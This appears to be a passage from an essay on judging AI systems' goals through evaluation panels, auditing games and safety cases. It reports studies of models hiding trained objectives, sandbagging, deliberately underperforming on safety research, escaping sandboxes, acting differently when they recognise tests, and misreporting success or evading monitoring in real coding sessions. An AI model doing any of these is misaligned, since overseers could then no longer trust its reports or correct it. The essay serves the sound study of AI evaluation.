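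But an interpretation has to fit more than one deletion. Ascribing goals is useful because it helps people predict what a system will do, and the three goals in the table lead to different predictions about the drawings. "The agent will delete the drawings" is true or false whether or not the agent has anything like a desire, and the panel cannot change that by choosing a kinder interpretation. If the agent knowingly deletes the only copy of drawings that the company needs, the responsible goal no longer fits its behaviour, so the interpretivist too should reject that interpretation.

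The company could also avoid the word "goal". It mainly needs to know whether, and how often, the agent will destroy things nobody can replace when told to save money. An interpretivist can accept that this question has an answer even if there is no hidden goal behind the agent's behavior.

Such predictions are in some ways easier to check for an AI system than for a person. Chalmers points out that researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of an AI system's algorithm and can find out what the system would do under various conditions. An engineer can copy the agent, give the copy a duplicate of the drawings and watch what it does. She can then start again with a different instruction, which nobody can do with an employee. If the agent's software chooses partly at random, as language models often do, the result is a frequency, such as 3 deletions in 100 runs.

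The engineer cannot try every situation, and the copy may behave differently if it recognises the test. Chalmers adds that no general method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, so some facts about a system may be impossible to work out. These limits are reasons to be less confident in a prediction, but the panel's verdict still doesn't make the prediction true or false.

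### Looking inside the agent

An interpreter can also use evidence other than behaviour. In a 1974 reply to Davidson, the philosopher David Lewis imagined someone who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Chalmers proposes a similar project for AI systems, in which the interpreter would start from the computational facts, such as a network's structure, weights, activity and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings.

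He calls the aim "thought logging", which means recording as many of a system's goals and judgments as possible while it works. If a careful agent deleted the backups, its log might contain the goal of lowering the bill, the judgment that nobody needs the old copies, and the deletion. A careless agent's log would lack that judgment, so the panel could tell the two agents apart even though they did the same thing.

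Chalmers says that the field does not yet have broad and reliable techniques for producing such a log. Researchers might find that the concepts "delete" and "drawings" are active in the agent's network, but both could be active whether the agent aims to delete the drawings or to avoid deleting them. He notes that current methods for finding belief-like states do not obviously extend to goals, and that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade thought logging.

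Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, investigate whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by examining their internal representations and their dispositions to act. They argue that models meet key conditions in several philosophical theories of representation. Meeting those conditions would not be enough to reassure the company, because the agent might accurately represent that the drawings are the only copy and delete them anyway. The panel needs to know how the agent is disposed to act on what it represents.

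### Questions that may have no answer

Even if every question about what the agent will do has an answer, some questions about its goals may not. Suppose one engineer says the agent aims to keep whatever the company needs, and another says it aims to keep whatever the company would miss. If the two descriptions lead to the same prediction in every situation the agent could meet, no test of its conduct can tell them apart. An interpretivist would say that no fact makes one description right and the other wrong. Chalmers says that theories which identify a state by how a system uses it often leave many such questions indeterminate. Here the panel can choose either description without misleading anyone about what the agent will do.

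The panel also has to decide what counts as a tendency. If the agent deletes irreplaceable files in 3 runs out of 100, nothing about the agent settles whether it "tends" to do so. Someone with authority over the standard can set the limit at one run in 100 or one in 1,000, but that choice doesn't change how often the agent deletes files.

An interpreter can explain the same act by different combinations of goals and beliefs. If the agent deletes the only copy of the drawings, it may be indifferent to losing them, or it may believe another copy exists. Chalmers describes a classic principle on which a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in a way that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. A single act therefore cannot show what the agent wants unless the interpreter assumes something about what it believes. The engineer can run the test again after telling the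 agent that no other copy exists. If it still deletes the drawings, it is more likely to be indifferent to losing them, though it may not have believed her.

The difference affects what the company should do next. An agent with a false belief may need only a better list of which files have copies. An accurate list will not stop an agent that is indifferent to the loss, so the company may have to retrain it or take away its permission to delete. A panel that rules only on whether the deletion was reasonable may never find out which problem the company has.

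The agent may also have no stable goal. Suppose it keeps the drawings in 97 runs out of 100 when the manager writes "please reduce storage costs", but in only 40 when he writes "cut costs by Friday". Such variation is plausible, because features of the test environment changed how models behaved in the *Propensity Inference* experiments. Chalmers suggests that a model may similarly have no stable belief on a subject if its answer depends on the wording of the question. He compares this with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief but may have one that depends on the context.

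If goals can be unstable in the same way, there may be no true yes-or-no answer to whether the agent aims to protect the company's data. A panel that had to answer would then mislead the company either way. The two frequencies would still be facts, and more useful to the company than a verdict. For example, the company could respond to them by stopping managers from giving the agent deadlines.

The concept of a goal may be too crude. Chalmers cites Patricia and Paul Churchland, who describe belief and desire as vague terms inherited from everyday psychology. He expects some notion like a goal to remain useful, but thinks researchers may replace the familiar categories with more precise ones. A company whose standard mentions "goals" might then have to rewrite the standard. It could choose the new terms, but it would still have to find out whether they applied to its agent.

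Another possibility, suggested by Anthropic, is that Claude's continuing commitment to safety and ethics may be "partly a matter of Claude's choice and self-interpretation" rather than an existing fact about its nature. If so, a verdict that Claude has this commitment may be partly about something not yet settled. Claude would then have some power to make the verdict true by adopting the commitment and acting on it. A panel could encourage this, perhaps by recommending further training, but it could not adopt the commitment on Claude's behalf.

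## What evaluation panels and red-team reviews can find out

A panel's tests can show how an AI system behaves, which is evidence about its goals, but the panel cannot make those goals acceptable by ruling that they are. Suppose the company with the storage agent wants to let it manage every department's files, and first asks the panel whether the agent will destroy things nobody can replace. The panel writes 20 test scenarios, runs the agent 50 times in each, grades the 1,000 logs and reports to the directors.

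### From the first scenario to the verdict

A panel chooses its scenarios before observing the agent, and that choice limits which faults it can find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden faults and gave an automated investigator various tools for finding them. One tool, Petri, expands short instructions into long conversations that probe a model. Its 106 standard instructions mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. When the investigator could read Petri's results, it discovered in 41 of 64 attempts that a model agreed with users even when they were wrong, compared with 17 without Petri. But it found another fault, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in only 37 attempts with Petri, compared with 60 without.

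The panel chooses the number of runs and the agent's tools and instructions, then observes what the agent does. Rare faults take many runs to detect. Suppose each run includes one deletion. An agent that destroys something important in one deletion out of 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a mistake, and an agent ten times safer has a 97 per cent chance. The directors would therefore learn little from 300 clean runs about which agent they have. With 3,000 runs, the chances fall to 5 and 74 per cent, so they would learn much more from a clean record.

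The failure rate also depends on how much temptation the testers build in. Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.2 model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. This is a large improvement on the test, but the 3.1 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 would do the same in an office, where few tasks require an escape.

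A grader, who may be a person or another model, then reads each log. The log shows what the agent did, but someone has to decide what counts as a breach, such as whether an agent destroyed a contract by moving the only copy to a folder that empties itself after 30 days. The wording of the grader's question can also affect the verdict. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On two sets of tests, GPT-5.4 recognised at most 5 per cent of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but more than 89 per cent when asked about the origin of the same transcripts.

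Next the panel has to combine the grades. Suppose the agent destroyed an irreplaceable file in 30 of the 1,000 runs, 25 of them in a scenario with a tight deadline and 5 in one with a full disk. The panel could truthfully report failures in 3 per cent of runs, in 10 per cent of scenarios, or in half the runs in the worst scenario. The agent passes if the company's rule allows failures in up to 5 per cent of all runs, but fails if the rule allows no more than 10 per cent in any one scenario. The overall figure would have been higher if the panel had written more scenarios with deadlines.

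The final report turns such figures into a verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", explaining that the company had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests were disclosed. The incidents happened regardless of how anyone classifies them, but Anthropic decides where "very low" ends. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then judges by feel whether a model has crossed one of its risk thresholds. He thinks most of the decisions have been good, but wants the company to explain what results would have led to a different one. A panel that writes down its limit before the tests at least cannot change that limit to fit the results.

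A review can also establish what a system does without establishing why. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding needless steps and abandoning working solutions when they gave it safety research, so they tested it on matched coding tasks. According to the results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the prompt presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it presented the work as capabilities research. Different motives could produce these scores. Astra may have been trying to slow safety research down. Marcus Williams, a researcher who commented on the finding, sees no evidence of such a strategy and thinks it simpler to suppose that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly.

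### How far a pass should change a belief

To learn anything from a pass, the directors need some idea of how often systems with good goals pass the review and how often systems with bad goals do. Let *p* be the probability, before the review, that a system's goals are bad. Let *g* be the share of systems with good goals that pass, and *b* the share of systems with bad goals that pass. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

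probability of bad goals after a pass = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*g*)

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of systems have bad goals, and that a review passes 80 per cent of those and 95 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 systems, 80 of the 100 bad ones and 855 of the 900 good ones would pass. A pass would therefore lower the probability that a system has bad goals only from 10 to 8.6 per cent (80 out of 935). If the review passed only 10 per cent of bad systems, the probability would fall to 1.2 per cent.

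| Share of bad systems that pass | Probability of bad goals after a pass | Probability of bad goals after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |

The prior belief and the treatment of good systems are the same in both rows, so the difference between a nearly worthless pass and a valuable one comes entirely from *b*, the chance that the review misses a bad goal. Even a senior panel's pass would be no evidence if bad systems passed as often as good ones.

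Even the weaker review is informative when a system fails it, because the probability that the system has bad goals then triples. For the same reason, red-team reviews are often more informative when they succeed in causing harm. A red-teamer who gets the agent to delete the only copy of the drawings has shown that this can happen. If she tries for a week without success, the agent may be careful, or she may have needed more time.

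Repeating a review helps if each attempt has an independent chance of catching the fault. Passing ten independent rounds of the weaker review would bring the probability of bad goals down to about 2 per cent. But if the 80 bad systems pass because they recognise tests and behave well in them, they will pass the tenth review as easily as the first, and the extra passes give no further evidence that the system's goals are good.

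### Five reviewers and one set of logs

Companies often try to make a verdict more reliable by asking several people. Suppose each of five reviewers is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 84 per cent of the time. When all five agree, they are right almost 99 per cent of the time.

Reviewers of the same system seldom make independent mistakes, because they usually read the same logs. In the extreme case, the logs alone determine what all five members of a panel conclude. If the logs are misleading 30 per cent of the time, the panel always agrees but is right only 70 per cent of the time, which is no better than one reviewer working alone.

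When reviewers share evidence, their agreement can look more reliable than it is, even in a less extreme case. Suppose the logs support the correct verdict in 80 per cent of reviews. Each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time in those reviews and 30 per cent of the time in the others, so each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall.

| Five reviewers, each right 70% of the time | Majority verdict right | Unanimous verdict right |
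|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 84% | 99% |
| Partly shared evidence | 79% | 89% |
| Everyone follows the same logs | 70% | 70% |

In the middle row, a panel of a thousand would still be right only about 80 per cent of the time, because nearly all its members would be wrong whenever the logs were misleading. The company would do better to pay one reviewer to run new scenarios, or to look at how its supplier trained the agent, than to add a sixth person to read the logs.

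Using models from different companies as graders may reduce shared mistakes, but it doesn't show which grader is right when they disagree. On one set of tests, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often disregarded explicit references to an evaluation and judged by the underlying task, while models from Anthropic and Google treated the references as decisive. The company learns from such disagreements which verdicts to doubt, as people do when two courts disagree.

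### Games with a known answer

All these calculations depend on how often reviewers miss a bad goal. Nobody can measure that rate from ordinary reviews, because nobody knows which of the systems that passed had bad goals. Researchers therefore use auditing games, in which investigators look for a goal or behaviour that others have deliberately trained into a model.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes the best-known game. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed a reward model, a program that rates answers during training, would rate highly. They first taught it about supposed flaws in such programs, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. The researchers then trained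 it to conceal its objective, and four teams tried to identify that objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

This was encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few for a reliable estimate, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an automated investigator, which can start afresh any number of times. They chose 14 faults, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained each fault into models in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56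 models in all. The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each attempt it made ten guesses about the fault, and a separate model checked whether any of them was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue. The target models' training made at least as much difference. The investigator's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent with the easiest group, which had learned their faults from documents, and 22.2 per cent with the hardest group, which had learned theirs from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

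Suppose a real review caught bad goals at those two rates and passed 95 per cent of good systems. A pass would lower a 10 per cent probability of bad goals to 5.4 per cent in the easier case and 8.3 per cent in the harder one. Even these figures may overstate the investigator's ability. One correct guess in ten counts as a success, but a company that received ten guesses would still have to find out which was true. And since all 56 models had a fault, the success rates do not measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model.

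An earlier game did test for false accusations, and the investigators did badly. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide their abilities by underperforming on tests. This fault is narrower than a bad goal but poses a similar problem for reviewers. One team trained five models, two that underperformed and three that were harmless. The harmless ones could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one that underperformed and accusing all three harmless ones. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing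 a coin for each model.

Taylor and colleagues did find a promising way to remove the fault. Training on a single correct answer from the test brought out the full ability of both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. A developer could still train every model this way without knowing which ones needed it.

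### From planted goals to ordinary ones

Success on planted faults could overstate or understate how well real reviews work. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each fault by giving a finished model a small amount of extra training. This changes a small part of what the model represents, and researchers can often read the change. A goal that develops gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the network and be harder to find. The investigator also knew that every model had something to find, but a reviewer of a new commercial model doesn't know whether it does and may stop early.

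On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues' first team built their models to defeat the second team, which ordinary training isn't designed to do. A model that came to underperform by accident might write out its reasoning about underperforming, and a reviewer could read it. But Taylor and colleagues add that a model capable of such reasoning might also resist investigation more cleverly. Both experiments relied mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, a much less capable model than the ones companies now submit for review.

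The games are therefore better evidence about methods than about miss rates. Reviewers have little reason to trust a method with a subtle fault if it cannot find one that someone planted. Finding the planted fault shows that the method sometimes works, but reviewers cannot use its success rate in the formula for a new model. The range between 22 and 51 per cent came from changing only how the researchers trained the same kinds of fault into the same model, and nobody knows which kind of training best resembles an ordinary developer's.

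Some evidence suggests that searches also find faults nobody planted. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that keep changing a task until a model misbehaves. These agents have discovered models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI cannot calculate from these discoveries what share of such faults its auditors find, because no one has a complete list.

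### When the model recognises a test

If a model recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), even a large and varied set of scenarios can be a poor sample of its conduct.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies did better than that company's older ones. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results don't show whether models would think about the difference unprompted.

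Models often consider whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues recount that in 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 20 per cent of cases early in its training and 80 per cent later. In a 2025 study of training against scheming by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the models' written reasoning often referred to tests, and the models acted covertly less often when they thought they were in one. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement after training.

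Three companies reported further increases in evaluation awareness in late 2026. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi finds it much higher in Google's new model, with mixed evidence on how much it matters. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

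*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, though one might expect a model that recognises a test to behave better. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models mentioned a test in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases and in 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones.

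Recognition alone does not seem to explain the gap, because telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference. Their guess about the test's purpose did matter. Infobae reports that models which correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8 per cent, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Success rose substantially when Hsu and Arnesen told models the right purpose and fell substantially when they told them the wrong one. Their sample is small and they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, but the experiment shows that evaluation awareness can make failing results misleading as well as passing ones.

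OpenAI adds that models that scored better on this test still tended to do better in real use. A company might therefore use such a test to choose the safer of two models, even if it cannot predict from the score how often either will misbehave.

Other evidence about the effect is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. The effect may be present in one model and absent in the next, so reviewers have to measure it in each model.

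Critics object that companies measure whether a model recognises a test more carefully than how this changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), published on LessWrong, examines a figure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each test transcript. The judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema finds almost nothing in the report about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to raise or lower her estimate of the risk.

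A reviewer can also decline to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument* notes that one outside evaluator did so because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In terms of the formula, the evaluator could no longer estimate how often a bad system would pass, so a pass would have sounded reassuring to the public but had no known value as evidence.

### Outside the tested settings

Test results may fail to predict how a model behaves elsewhere, even if the model never suspects a test. An engineer who has tested a beam under several loads can predict how it will behave under the loads in between, because she understands how steel bends. No one has an equally good theory of how a language model's behavior changes from one situation to another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings tested.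 Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that the problem grows as evaluators move from a single model to a system with tools and then to several systems working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. Employees of AI companies do much of the testing, so their results may make a model look slightly more cautious than it is with the public.

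The obvious remedy is to watch the system in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's conduct when it doesn't think they are looking. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) did something close to this with 8,600 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In about 2 per cent of sessions, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for instance by saying it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one. The agent seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent of sessions, some of which may be the same ones.

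These rates come from real work, so artificial scenarios cannot have distorted them. But they cover only the work that people happened to give the agents and the misconduct that the graders recognised. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations does not help anyone anticipate new problems. A company that wants to know whether its agent would destroy the only copy of a database needs to find out before it happens in real use.

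OpenAI tries to combine the two approaches by removing identifying details from old user conversations and having a new model continue from the same point. When the task involves tools, another model simulates their responses. The company acknowledges that the new model may detect from inconsistencies in these simulations that the situation is artificial. As models get better at this, evidence that was strong enough to justify confidence in an old model may be too weak for its successor.

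Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are still among the industry's best evidence about safety. If the storage agent protects irreplaceable files in a wide range of realistic scenarios, the directors have better reason to trust it than if nobody had tested it, though less reason to trust it with a task unlike any the panel tried.

### Looking inside the system and at its training

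A reviewer who cannot rely on behaviour can examine the system's internal activity or the data that shaped it. In the game that Marks and colleagues ran, the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team without them failed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple statistical test that could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Reviewers might therefore detect that a model recognises a test even when it never says so. In a 2025 experiment, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. If this worked reliably on commercial models, reviewers could remove much of the uncertainty about evaluation awareness.

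So far, tools that read or alter a model's internal activity have not reliably helped investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five such tools. On the models that were easiest to investigate, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained more strongly not to confess, the investigator did slightly worse with them than without. A tool meant to make models more honest lowered overall success from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, because the models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed the false leads.

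Internal tools sometimes helped a great deal. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this fault once in 16 attempts by talking to one of the models, and 8 times with a tool that revealed concepts related to regulation in the model's activity. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two tools that only prompted the model. Taylor and colleagues' investigators also got a correct warning from an internal test for deception. The test raised false alarms too, because of the other team's decoy habits, and the investigators could not tell which warnings to believe.

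These results count against relying on internal tools alone, but they leave the value of training data largely untested. Sheshadri and colleagues did not give their investigator the data used to instil the faults, whereas the three successful teams in the earlier game could search theirs. Outside reviewers of commercial models have rarely had such access. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give some of it to four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at the company for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Its access includes relevant training data and versions of models saved during training. Apollo will assess four claims:

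1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. Any reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The second claim depends on tests, with all their difficulties, while the first depends on records of what training rewarded, which do not change when a model suspects it is being tested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a separate six-week project in which members of Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar faults. This is the part of a review that outsiders find hardest to judge from a published score.

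Because the same rewards can fit several goals, reviewers cannot determine from training records which goal a system has, but they can use the records to decide which goals to look for. Suppose they learn from the records that the storage agent's trainers rewarded it for the figure in the cost report and never compared that figure with the actual bill. The panel then has a good reason to add a scenario in which the agent can edit the report.

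## What a safety-case sign-off decides

The panel's tests cover only part of what the directors need to know about the storage agent. The directors also have to consider whether staff could recover a file the agent deleted by mistake, and how many losses the company could bear. A safety case brings the answers together in one written argument, which the directors can sign off or send back.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

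Engineers build a safety case from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is anything that bears on a claim, such as a test log. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one. Suppose the top claim is that the storage agent will permanently destroy fewer than one irreplaceable file a year on average. Two claims support it:

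1. The agent makes about 6,000 deletions a year, and about one in 1,000 removes an irreplaceable file.
2. The storage software keeps deleted files in a holding folder for 30 days, and staff restore 95 per cent of the irreplaceable ones in that time.

The argument is that the agent deletes six irreplaceable files a year and staff fail to restore 5 per cent of them, so the company loses 0.3 files a year, or about one every three years. The first figure comes from the panel's test logs, and the second from a trial in which an engineer deleted 200 files without warning and staff restored 190.

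A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a step in the argument. Suppose files in the holding folder still count towards the storage bill, and the agent has permission to empty the folder. An agent that wants to lower the bill, whatever the company loses, would have the same reason to empty the folder as to delete the files. If it emptied the folder after half of its mistakes, the company would lose 3.15 files a year, more than ten times the estimate. The multiplication treated the holding folder as a separate safeguard, but whether the folder works depends on the agent's goal.

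Reviewers write each defeater next to the step it attacks and record what the company did about it:

| Defeater | Step it attacks | Company's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can empty the holding folder | Staff restore 95 per cent | Removes the permission and checks that the agent cannot get it back | Resolved |
| Staff may not miss a file until after 30 days | Staff restore 95 per cent | Estimates one extra loss every five years | Accepted |
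| The agent recognised the tests and took more care in them | One deletion in 1,000 | None yet | Open |

The company resolved the first defeater by removing a permission, without needing to find out what the agent was trying to do. Accepting the second raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 files a year, which is still below the limit. Nobody has estimated how much the third might add, so the argument is unfinished.

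### The finding and the decision

A director who writes "approved" on this safety case may mean that the argument is sound, that the company will accept the risk, or both. Judging the argument sound is a finding, like the arbitrator's assessment of the damage, while accepting the risk is an exercise of power, like her award. If the agent can still empty the folder by some other route, the argument is unsound no matter who signed it, but the permission to start work still takes effect.

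A hospital might agree that the argument is sound and still refuse the agent, because it can't accept losing a patient's records every two or three years. A director whose servers will be full by midnight might approve the agent even though she thinks the argument is weak. She would be accepting a risk without knowing its size, and her approval would not resolve the open defeater.

Common wording makes it easy to confuse the size of a risk with someone's willingness to take it or impose it on other people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper on applying the method to advanced AI, uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk". The second phrase covers both.

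Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most capable models. OpenAI's leadership may approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI (2026) calls this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that a model must pass one safety review before employees may use it for practical work and another before release. The advisory group "may" review the conclusions, so its involvement doesn't appear to be automatic.

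Under Google DeepMind's plan, the same "appropriate corporate governance bodies" both review and approve the response when a model's test results reach an alert threshold, a warning that the model may be close to a dangerous ability. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes this rule. It lists two DeepMind councils and one Google council as examples, joined by "and/or", so an outsider can't tell in advance which council will decide.

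Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. High-risk cases also went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes regular risk reports. The Trust can request an outside review of these reports, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report.

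None of these arrangements gives an outside reviewer a veto. Outsiders can say whether they find the argument sound, and the company decides what to do about it.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's most capable models at the time. Their top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend. The argument had two main premises:

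1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also have basic situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. That conclusion is about the model's abilities, so anyone who signed off this case would not be declaring the model's goals acceptable. Like the company that stopped its agent from emptying the folder, Phuong and colleagues were trying to show that the model would be safe whatever its goals were.

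In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report an outside review of the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that aims for enough confidence that no credible doubt could change the conclusion. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise they worked from published documents. Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that the group would not settle too early on one opinion. To counter the safety case authors' bias towards their own conclusion, the reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

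The reviewers first had to work out what the claim meant, because Phuong and colleagues had not defined "severe harm". Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, rather than the company, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers answered that until society agrees, the company has to state what its safety case covers. They set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. A review with a lower threshold could have reached a different verdict on the same evidence.

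The reviewers could not tell where the model would be used either. The case covered "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, whose roughly 185,000 employees maintain Android, Chrome and Search. A model with access to those products could do far more damage than one confined to a laboratory.

The argument that exceptional stealth is needed also assumed that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found two counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Ordinary controls failed to stop either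 change, even though nobody had skillfully hidden it.

CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so Google DeepMind could reply that its premise was about deliberate harm, which supervisors may be better at preventing. But if a fault can pass the usual checks unnoticed, a model would not need exceptional stealth to plant the same fault on purpose. The premise needed more support than what the reviewers describe as a short paragraph of analogy between AI systems and employees.

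The evidence for the second premise came from tests of stealth and situational awareness. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model does not reliably display top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached similar conclusions about situational awareness. They did not publish numerical estimates, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who did this work said it made them examine the evidence carefully, but they did not find the results directly useful.

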